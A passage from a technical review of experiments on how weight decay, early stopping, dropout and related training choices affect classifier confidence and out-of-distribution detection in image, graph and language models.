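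Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues added abstaining as a fifth option and set the reward at +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among the other four options averages −1.75. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it was 0, the model increasingly abstained.

These test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning data and were unfamiliar only in the knowledge they required. The results do not cover types of questions that were absent from fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues report that models tend to give nonsensical responses to those.

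The other task was TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with short written answers. Comparing three models on this task separates general caution from caution about unfamiliar questions. The first model was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. For the second, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know". That model answered most familiar questions correctly and responded "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. The third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. Its mix of responses did not change with the familiarity of the test questions.

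## Controlled experiments that change weight decay

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that predictions moved towards the best constant with and without weight decay, but their networks also differed in data, architecture and learning rate. A controlled experiment trains the same network on the same data and varies only the decay. If decay acted as an ignorance prior, more decay would lower mean confidence on OOD inputs and raise the AUROC.

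### Removing weight decay from image classifiers

In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a standard recipe, then retrained it with one change at a time. They removed weight decay in one run, and in others kept it but changed the data augmentation, the momentum or the learning-rate schedule. They tested each network on six collections of unfamiliar images, including house numbers, scenes and textures, using two scores. These were softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the training classes, relative to those features' usual spread.

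With the standard recipe, confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images rejected 52% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Across runs, more accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar images better. The network without weight decay detected them less well than other versions with similar accuracy, so lower accuracy cannot explain the shortfall.

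A uniform change in the size of the logits would alter the AUROC only slightly, so a large shortfall would suggest that weight decay has a selective effect. But Mariani and colleagues show this run only as a point on a plot, give no numbers for it and do not report repeated runs. They also describe the shortfall without separating the two scores. Lowering the learning rate in steps caused a similar shortfall. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, raised accuracy but made confidence a worse detector. Detection therefore depends on many parts of the training recipe, including weight decay.

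A higher AUROC is also not always better. Some of the unfamiliar images showed the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, and the networks that were better at flagging new classes were also better at flagging these images. For example, a network might give low confidence to a photograph of a dog because the photograph looks unusual, even though "dog" is one of its classes and the right answer.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that removing decay improved detection. (This is not the Zhou of *FixNorm*.) The network was a DenseNet, an image classifier in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. Zhou trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a decay of 0.0001 and with none, and measured the following AUROCs:

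| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with decay | CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| iSUN scenes | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.961 |

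The AUROC rose in eight of the ten comparisons. Accuracy fell, from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 72% on CIFAR-100.

Zhou computed these AUROCs from a score that combines the largest softmax probability with the errors of two small networks. One network rebuilds the classifier's last-layer features from the logits, and the other rebuilds the logits from the softmax output. The score works best when the largest probability is very close to 1 for familiar images, and Zhou removed the decay because it keeps training from raising the probability that far. Zhou also retrained the last layer without decay before computing the score, so the comparison mainly measures how decay affects the features.

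Zhou also plotted histograms of the softmax scores. The DenseNet trained without weight decay was less accurate and tended to be less confident on familiar images than the one trained with it. Removing decay therefore doesn't always make a classifier more confident, because it can also reduce accuracy.

Some of the high AUROCs may be due to the test images. Mariani and colleagues found that resizing left noise in a widely used set of photographs, which makes the photographs easier for feature-based methods to detect. Zhou's resized images appear to come from that set.

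Zhou's second classifier, a Wide-ResNet trained without weight decay, had shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference was large enough to make an early version of the score fail. Short vectors gave the unfamiliar images small reconstruction errors, and the AUROC for cropped LSUN scenes was only 0.075. Dividing the error by the length of the vector raised the AUROC to 0.981. So features can shrink on unfamiliar images without explicit weight decay, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues also found.

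### Weight decay changes how the network trains

Changing only the decay coefficient changes more than the penalty on the weights. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without decay, starting from different learning rates. After 250 passes through the data, they lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. Some networks with decay ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different error rates on test images.

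This result is hard to reconcile with the view that weight decay works as a prior. If decay is interpreted as a Gaussian prior, networks with the same training loss and the same sum of squared weights are equally probable, so the prior cannot explain why the networks that started with a larger learning rate made fewer errors.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay works by maintaining noise in the gradients. Without decay, a classifier's weights can keep growing, the training loss approaches zero, and the gradients from individual batches shrink. Decay stops this growth, so with a large learning rate the gradients stay large and noisy. The noise moves training towards networks whose outputs change less when their weights change. On Tiny ImageNet, pairs of learning rate η and decay λ with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors.

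Mariani and colleagues, like Zhou, removed weight decay without changing the learning rate, so they may also have removed this useful noise. To isolate the effect of the penalty, an experimenter would have to retune the learning rate for each level of decay, as the *FixNorm* experiments did for accuracy. D'Angelo and colleagues measured test error rather than confidence on OOD inputs, so their experiments don't show whether the noise affects OOD detection.

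### Calibration and the last layer

Research on confidence and weight decay began with inputs similar to the training data. The usual starting point is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo and colleagues (2017). A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. When Hein and colleagues chose their baselines, they already regarded it as well known that weight decay reduces overconfidence. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work for the observation that changing the weight decay of a whole network changes its confidence, in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*.

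However, Huang and colleagues point out that changing the overall weight decay to calibrate a network often lowers its accuracy a great deal. Many later papers instead correct the confidence after training, for example with temperature scaling, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

Huang and colleagues change weight decay only in the last layer of graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Ordinary deep classifiers tend to be overconfident, but graph neural networks tend to be underconfident, meaning that more than 80% of the predictions they make with 0.8 confidence are correct. Weight decay that improves an image classifier's calibration can therefore worsen a graph network's.

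They prove that at each training step, last-layer decay has the same effect as dividing part of the new logits by a temperature

τ = 1/(1 − ηλ)

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, τ is only 1.000005. But the shrinkage recurs at every step, and it stops reducing the weights only when the gradient from the data balances it. For the last-layer weight vector wᵢ of class i, this balance is

λwᵢ = Σ (1 − sᵢ)h − Σ sᵢh

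Here h is the feature vector of a training example and sᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i for that example. The first sum runs over the examples of class i and the second over all other examples. If the network assigned probability 1 to the correct class of every training example, both sums would be zero and so would the weights. A network with nonzero weights must therefore assign a probability below 1 to the correct class of some training examples.

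The equation also separates a selective effect of decay from a general one. The selective effect is to remove any component of wᵢ in directions that the training features leave unused. At the balance point, wᵢ is a weighted sum of training features, so this removal is complete for every positive λ, and stronger decay cannot reduce the last layer's response to those directions any further. The general effect is that stronger decay brings the classes' weight vectors closer together on average, as Huang and colleagues prove for fixed features, which reduces logit gaps for familiar inputs too.

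The experiments measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 20 groups of predictions sorted by confidence, weighted by group size. In a graph attention network trained on 20 labelled papers per class, lowering only the last layer's weight decay reduced the ECE from 15.6% to about 4% on Cora, a citation network, and from 21.2% to about 7% on the larger CoraFull network. Varying the decay of all layers in another graph network on Cora improved calibration much less and reduced accuracy.

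Last-layer decay thus made these networks too unsure of inputs they usually classified correctly. The test points came from the same graphs as the training points, so the experiments cannot show whether confidence would have changed more or less on OOD inputs.

### When strong decay makes the prediction constant

Strong enough weight decay can make a network's output independent of its input. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) varied the decay of networks with three hidden layers and found that those with a decay above 0.2 learned constant functions. Lengerich and colleagues regard this as a failure of training and a reason why decay cannot match the benefits of dropout.

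In this experiment, though, a constant was also the correct prediction, because the data consisted of 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs each and a target drawn independently of them. The result shows that strong decay can make a network predict a constant, but it doesn't show that decay would flatten predictions on unfamiliar inputs while preserving a real pattern on familiar ones.

The classifier with one training example at +1 and one at −1 does contain a real pattern, and it shows how abruptly decay can erase one. Replace its single weight with a product of four equal weights, as in a network with three hidden layers of one unit each. If the product is w, each weight is w^(1/4), and the penalty (λ/2) times the sum of the four squares is 2λ√w. Training then minimises

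log(1 + exp(−w)) + 2λ√w

Near w = 0, the square root rises much faster than the first term falls. Zero is therefore a local minimum for every positive λ, and once decay has made the weights small enough, training cannot escape from it. For λ above about 0.20, zero is also the best solution overall. (That this is close to the threshold of Lengerich and colleagues is a coincidence, because their data and loss were different.)

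Just below this value of λ, the best solution is w ≈ 1.7, which gives a confidence of about 0.85 on the two training examples and more than 0.999 at x = 5. Just above this value, the best solution outputs 0.5 everywhere. As with two layers, no strength of weight decay makes the best solution confident on the training examples and uncertain at x = 5.

### Choosing a rule without expressing doubt

Weaker decay can change predictions on unfamiliar inputs without making them flatter. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two rules fit these data perfectly. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many opening as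 closing parentheses, while the nesting rule also requires the string to be properly nested.

The OOD strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". The two rules classify these strings differently, and the training data do not determine which rule is right. An ignorance prior would give each answer a probability near 0.5.

Li and colleagues varied the weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01), the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer, the random starting weights and the order of the data. They kept the learning rate fixed and used no dropout. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on validation strings like those in training. On the OOD strings, all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the equal-count rule and output "true". Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without it, 18 followed a cruder rule and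 output "true" only if the string began with an opening parenthesis.

This first-symbol rule would fail on half of the false training strings, so the 18 networks cannot have been using it on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early in training. On this account, the networks later learned to suppress the rule on familiar strings, but it still determined their answers on unfamiliar ones, and weight decay removes such leftover rules. This resembles the way weight decay shrinks a weight on an unused input.

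But direct shrinkage alone would have been too slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.001, each step removes one ten-millionth of a weight's value. The networks trained on a million examples in total, so even with one example per step, a weight with no gradient would have lost less than a tenth of its value. Either the optimiser applied the decay more strongly, as the older version of Adam does, or decay favoured the equal-count rule in some other way.

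Weight decay made the networks agree more without making them more uncertain. Given a string that begins with a closing parenthesis, 18 of the one-layer networks trained without decay answer "false" and 12 answer "true". With decay, all of them answer "true", which removes the disagreement that would have signalled an unfamiliar input. If each network is certain of its answer, decay raises the average predicted probability of "true" from 0.4 to 1.

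Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the OOD strings, which counts a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Decay may also have made individual networks less sure of their answers, which accuracy would not detect. Their results do show that decay changed which answer the networks gave, and that the direction of the change depended on depth. Decay again favoured the equal-count rule in three-layer networks, but it favoured the nesting rule in two-layer networks. Even if decay favours simple functions, one cannot tell which function is simplest for a network without knowing its architecture.

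### Smaller and less nonlinear networks

Other ways of simplifying a network do lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Simplification Is All You Need Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to excessive complexity. They simplified networks by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, and by removing some of the ReLU operations. Each method reduced overconfidence on OOD inputs, and combining them worked better than competing methods.

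These experiments changed the networks' size and nonlinearity, not their weight decay. A large network with small weights can still have many ReLU units and many regions with different affine formulas, so decay doesn't necessarily simplify it in the same way. Distillation also changes the training targets. If the larger network gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the small network learns to be less certain than it would from the label "cat" alone.

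Removing ReLUs also doesn't avoid the limit that Hein and colleagues proved, because a classifier without ReLUs is still affine. Simpler networks may be less confident on ordinary unfamiliar photographs, but not on inputs scaled up indefinitely.

### Language models

Large language models see most of their training text only about once, so weight decay has little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on web text, using the optimiser AdamW and a decay of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero even without decay, but the runs with decay ended with a lower training loss.

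Their explanation resembles the one in *FixNorm*: weight decay keeps the weights small, so each update changes their direction more. The size of this change, called the effective learning rate, is about η/‖w‖ with AdamW. The higher rate adds noise early in training but leads to a lower loss at the end.

To test the explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided in full 32-bit precision, but the adjusted run diverged in bfloat16, a shorter number format common in language-model training. In another test, with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while decay kept training stable. They conclude that weight decay is useful mainly for these effects on training, and rarely for the penalty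 itself.

Weight decay at these strengths could still remove weights that receive no gradient from the training data. In the standard set-up, the learning rate fell gradually from 0.0006 to a tenth of that over 50,000 steps. Such a weight would have shrunk to about a fifth of its starting value with a decay of 0.1, and to less than 1% with a decay of 0.3. As with the blood marker that was absent from every training patient, the model might then ignore an unfamiliar feature and make a confident prediction from the familiar ones.

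These results concern loss and stability, and neither determines how confident a language model is on unfamiliar text, so the effect of decay on that confidence is still an open question. The matched runs would be a good way to study it because they have the same loss curve and effective learning rate but differ in whether decay was acting on the weights. If they also had the same confidence on unfamiliar text, any effect of decay on confidence would come from the learning rate rather than from a prior.

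## Experiments on training length and surveys of whole training recipes

The effect of early stopping on confidence depends on what the skipped updates would have done. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, many later updates mainly enlarge the logits for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy has settled

Take again the classifier with one weight w and training examples at +1 and −1, and start w at zero. After one step it classifies both examples correctly, but the loss log(1 + exp(−w)) still falls whenever w grows. Without weight decay, gradient descent with small steps follows

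dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The solution satisfies w + exp(w) = t + 1, so w is close to log t once training has run for a while. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | Weight | Confidence on the training points | Confidence at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
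| 100,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Linear classifiers with many inputs behave similarly if a flat boundary can separate the classes. Once the direction of the weight vector has settled, the training examples nearest the boundary have a loss of roughly exp(−am), where a is the vector's length and m is their distance from the boundary. The length grows at a rate proportional to exp(−am), so after training for time t it is about log(t)/m.

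Weight decay makes this growth level off at a finite size, and early stopping ends training while the weights are still growing. With a decay of 0.0005, the weight in the example settles at 5.83. Without decay, it reaches 5.83 after about 3,500 steps. Stopping there gives the same classifier, except that early stopping leaves weights on unused inputs at their starting values.

Both methods lower the confidence on every input without changing how the inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC of this classifier doesn't depend on when training stops. That ranking can be entirely wrong. In *No True State-of-the-Art*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) constructed a two-dimensional example in which the OOD points lie much further from the boundary than the familiar ones. A linear classifier classified every familiar test point correctly but was more confident on the OOD points, giving an AUROC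 of 0. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gave an AUROC of 1. Stopping earlier would have made the classifier less confident on every point, but the AUROC would still have been 0 if the boundary had stayed in the same place.

Deep networks also become more confident long after their accuracy has levelled off. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using Adam with its default settings, which include no weight decay. They tested them on CIFAR-10 and on three other collections of photographs of the same ten classes. The accuracies, averaged over ten random starts, were as follows:

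| Images | After 5 epochs | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, test | 81% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 68% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 66% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 56% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the networks' averaged predictions were close to uniform for most of the ordinary test images. The test loss began to rise at about epoch 5, which Şimşek and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. From epoch 10 on, the accuracies hardly changed, but the networks kept becoming more confident as their weights grew.

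The effect of early stopping therefore depends on the stopping rule. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would end this training at about epoch 5. Stopping at the highest validation accuracy would mean training for longer, which would raise accuracy by about two percentage points and make the network more confident. Stopping after one epoch would give nearly flat predictions, but the network would then be as uncertain about ordinary test images as an ignorance prior would make it about foreign ones.

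### Longer training and OOD detection

In experiments with text and image classifiers, longer training changed the AUROC more than it would have if it had only multiplied the logits by a constant. Such scaling alone would hardly affect the AUROC.

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned three pretrained language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts or questions. They saved each model after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps, used three random seeds, and tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) texts, taken from other sources, could be detected with each saved version. Longer training made detection worse for every model and every score, except for the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. The false positive rate worsened more steeply than the AUROC. This rate is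 the share of familiar texts flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD texts.

Growing logits cannot be the whole explanation, because detection also got worse with a score that Colombo and colleagues designed. This score averages a text's features over all layers of the network and measures how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. Multiplying all the features by the same number would not change the score, so longer training must have changed where the features of unfamiliar texts lay relative to those of familiar ones.

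The models had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss did not rise even after 20,000. Stopping when the loss no longer improved would have ended training near the start of the decline, while a rule that stops only when the loss rises would have let training run to the end. Colombo and colleagues recommend early stopping for OOD detection on these grounds.

All the models used a dropout rate of 0.2, which did not prevent the decline. They also used a weight decay of 0.01, but with a learning rate of 0.00001 this would have shrunk a weight by at most 0.2% in 20,000 steps. The experiment therefore comes close to varying training length alone. It measured how well the scores ranked the texts, so it doesn't show how flat the predictions were at any point.

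Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *Average of Pruning* that an image classifier can get worse at detecting unfamiliar images while its accuracy still improves. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0002 and tracked its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. At first, AUROC and test accuracy rose together. As the training error approached zero, the AUROC fell although test accuracy kept rising. Towards the end, accuracy was stable but the AUROC swung sharply from one epoch to the next.

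The learning rate also changed during this run, dropping to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Mariani and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate in steps can itself harm detection. A network stopped before the first drop has therefore trained for less time and only at the high learning rate.

The late swings also make comparisons of single networks risky. When Cheng and colleagues moved a finished network's weights slightly in random directions, its AUROC changed sharply. Averaging the weights over the later part of training made the AUROC much steadier, but the earlier decline remained. A difference between one network with weight decay and one without could therefore be due to when each run happened to end.

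### How AUROC can fall while accuracy rises

Cheng and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model that has two classes and two kinds of feature. One special feature has an average of +1 for one class, −1 for the other, and 0 for OOD inputs. There are also d common features, such as textures found in all sorts of photographs. Their averages are only +0.01 or −0.01, but they are the same for OOD inputs as for familiar ones. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier is

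f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 × (x₂ + x₃ + … + x_d₊₁)

where x₁ is the special feature. The sign of f gives the class, and its size determines the confidence. The test error and the AUROC follow from these assumptions:

| Common features d | Average size of output, familiar class | Average size of output, OOD group | Test error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 8% | 0.67 |
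| 50,000 | 6 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.61 |
| 500,000 | 51 | 50 | almost 0 | 0.54 |

The averages are for inputs whose common features lean towards the same class. Having more common features makes the classifier more accurate, but these features add as much to the output for OOD inputs as for familiar ones, and they also add noise. As their number grows, the AUROC therefore rises slightly and then falls. In experiments with Wide-ResNets of increasing width, accuracy rose steadily while the AUROC rose and then fell, as in the model.

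The model can also be used to compare penalties such as the lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights. In the solution that Cheng and colleagues use, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each weight. Subtracting 0.01 removes all the common features but keeps 99% of the weight on the special one. With 50,000 common features, this raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.64 but also raises the test error to 16%.

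Weight decay, with its squared penalty, instead shrinks all the weights in this model by the same factor at any given strength. Gradient descent from zero weights on unlimited data also keeps the weights in the same proportions to one another, whenever it stops. Here, both weight decay and early stopping lower the confidence on every input without changing the AUROC.

For the same reason, the model alone doesn't explain why a real network's AUROC falls during training. For that to happen, the network would have to learn the common features later than the special ones. Cheng and colleagues propose that this happens when a network with little training error left starts to memorise individual examples, and so picks up noisy features that many datasets share.

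To remove such features, they pruned their networks. After each training run, they deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. Nine rounds leave about one weight in eight. Pruning reduced the decline in OOD detection during training. In the final ResNet-18, it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence, averaged over six OOD collections, from 0.916 to 0.929. Combining pruning with weight averaging raised the AUROC to 0.933. Deleting weights at random made detection worse. Setting small weights to zero helped networks that already had weight decay, which is consistent with the difference between the lasso and the squared penalty.

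### Removing the reward for larger logits

LogitNorm, a method that removes the incentive to enlarge the logits, offers a more direct test of whether logit growth harms detection. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, first measured the average length of the logit vector while a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It kept growing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers. They then divided each logit vector f by its own length ‖f‖ before computing the loss:

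loss = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class and τ is a constant, set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The logit vector used in the loss therefore always has length 1/τ, or 25. Doubling all the logits no longer changes the loss, and the network can lower it only by turning the vector towards the correct class. τ must be small enough for the network to fit the data. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss could not fall below about 1.42.

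Wei and colleagues trained networks with each loss for 200 epochs, five times each, and tested softmax confidence on six collections of OOD images:

| Trained on | Loss | Average AUROC | OOD images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 0.969 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 0.751 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 0.857 | 58% |

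LogitNorm improved the AUROC for every collection while maintaining accuracy. The smallest improvement, from 0.756 to 0.771, was for a CIFAR-100 network tested on photographs of places.

LogitNorm makes predictions from the logits at their original length, which can differ between inputs. In one pair of images, the ordinary network had a confidence of 1.0 on both the familiar and the OOD image, while the LogitNorm network had 0.66 on the familiar image and 0.14 on the OOD one. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, these values correspond to logit gaps of about 2.9 and 0.4. The LogitNorm network trained on CIFAR-10 gave most OOD images a confidence of around 0.1, so its predictions on them were almost flat and separable from those on familiar images. An ignorance prior would behave this way, but the LogitNorm network also became less sure of familiar images.

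Every network in this comparison used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a dropout rate of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the ordinary loss still had high confidence on most images, both familiar and OOD. At these strengths, the two regularisers together did not make it uncertain on most OOD images.

The results support the view that rewarding larger logits harms detection, but they don't imply that early stopping would help as much as LogitNorm. Early stopping leaves that reward in place until training ends, whereas LogitNorm changes every update. Wei and colleagues also tried penalizing the length of the logit vector, which did not work well. This penalty is closer to weight decay because it restrains the growth of the logits without removing the reward for it.

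Weight decay may contribute to LogitNorm's success. Under cross-entropy, shrinking the last layer raises the loss, so the gradient counteracts weight decay. LogitNorm's loss doesn't change when all the logits shrink together, so weight decay could keep them small. Training with LogitNorm and no weight decay would test this.

### When longer training helps

Longer training can help networks recognise familiar objects from unfamiliar views. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations and illuminations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on images that showed each object only in some positions, orientations or lighting conditions, then tested them on the combinations of object and condition left out of training. For example, a network might see one car from the front and another from the side during training,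 then have to recognise the first car from the side.

Sakai and colleagues compared 100 epochs of training, enough for accuracy on familiar combinations to level off, with 1,000 epochs, which they call late stopping. The longer training improved average accuracy on unfamiliar combinations in 9 of 12 settings, by up to 22.2 percentage points. They suggest that units inside the network come to respond to one object regardless of the view. However, their measure of this change increased in only 6 of the 12 settings. Accuracy improved in five of those six and in four of the other six.

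These results don't contradict the experiments on detection. A car seen from a new side still has a correct label, so a network that recognises it should be confident, and an ignorance prior that kept its predictions flat would hide that ability. A house number has no correct label among the classes of CIFAR-10, so there the same prior would prevent an unjustified answer. Sakai and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, and they chose each method's learning rate by accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. A programmer with only familiar examples could not choose it that way, and would see no reason to train beyond 100 epochs.

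Late training could also help detection through neural collapse, which leaves more space between the classes where unfamiliar inputs can stand out. Neural collapse also spreads the last layer's weight vectors evenly, which worked well for detection in Pearce and colleagues' experiments. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from growing logits may depend on the detection score. A score based on distances between features can use the extra space, whereas softmax confidence also rises with the size of the logits.

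### Fifty-six versions of one network

In practice, people who want higher accuracy rarely change training length alone. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes. All were ResNet-50s, so architecture could not affect the comparison. The recipes included the original one, many kinds of data augmentation, training on deliberately altered images (adversarial training), pretraining on unlabelled images, and modern recipes that combine several improvements. Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 detection scores on eight OOD collections, ranging from classes similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

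The average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then declined slightly, though it fell much more for some scores than for others. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation, was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it.

Adversarially trained networks account for most of the rise. They make more mistakes on familiar images, and softmax confidence is often low when a network is wrong. On average, confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. Weighting these two figures by accuracy gives an AUROC of 0.81 for a network with 56% accuracy and 0.85 for one with 76%. So better accuracy on familiar images can raise the AUROC by almost five points even if the predictions on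 OOD images stay the same. Rising accuracy may also be why detection improves early in training.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline at high accuracy to strong regularisation. MixUp (training on blends of two images), CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) and a modern recipe from the torchvision library all compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD images overlapped more. These methods make the network's outputs on different inputs more alike, which lowers the AUROC even if they reduce overconfidence.

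Part of the decline may come from the detection scores. Many performed best or nearly best on the original recipe, which their developers probably designed them for. The match between network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the network or the score alone, and the type of OOD data accounted for 34%. Scores based on distances or feature statistics were generally more stable across recipes than scores that rely on the logits or particular feature values.

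Two groups of networks in the survey differ in their listed number of training epochs:

| Recipe | Epochs | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 90 | 77.4% | 0.881 |
| PixMix | 180 | 78.2% | 0.873 |
| MoCo v3 | 100 | 69.0% | 0.841 |
| MoCo v3 | 300 | 72.8% | 0.853 |
| MoCo v3 | 1,000 | 74.6% | 0.856 |

Doubling the training of PixMix, which blends training photographs with abstract pictures, slightly reduced the AUROC. Longer training slightly raised the AUROC for MoCo v3, which learns features from unlabelled photographs before a classifier is trained on them. There are no class logits during that pretraining, so their growth cannot affect the features MoCo v3 learns then. The differences in both groups are small compared with the spread of about 9 to 12 points around each average.

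### Why whole recipes cannot isolate one regulariser

None of the survey's categories varies only weight decay, dropout or early stopping. A modern recipe may combine several augmentations, label smoothing, weight averaging and a longer training schedule, so a lower AUROC could come from any one of these or a combination.

Label smoothing, for example, changes the effect of longer training. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly smaller value and spreads the rest over all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by log(9,001), or about 9.1. Larger gaps increase the loss, so extra epochs don't keep widening the gap without limit. A survey that compares a short schedule without label smoothing to a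 long one with it cannot measure the effect of training length under either loss.

Training length also changes the effect of weight decay, because extra steps at the same decay coefficient remove more of the network's response to directions that the training data doesn't use. The extra steps may also enlarge the logits or add features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

An experimenter would need to train 32 versions of the network to separate the effects of five such ingredients, each either present or absent. Each version would need its own tuned learning rate, and several random starts because the AUROC varies so much late in training. The experimenter would have to record both the AUROC and the mean confidence on OOD images.

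## Experiments with dropout, in training and at prediction time

A network trained with dropout could show uncertainty on OOD inputs in two ways. If users switch dropout off for prediction, as they normally do, the network's single output could spread probability more evenly. If they leave it on, as in test-time dropout, the outputs from different masks could disagree. Most of the research studies this disagreement.

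### Dropout in training only

Few experiments isolate how dropout during training affects predictions on OOD inputs. This would require comparing two otherwise identical networks, one trained with dropout and one without, with dropout off in both for prediction. Researchers usually compare a network that never uses dropout with one that uses it in both training and prediction, so any difference could come from either use.

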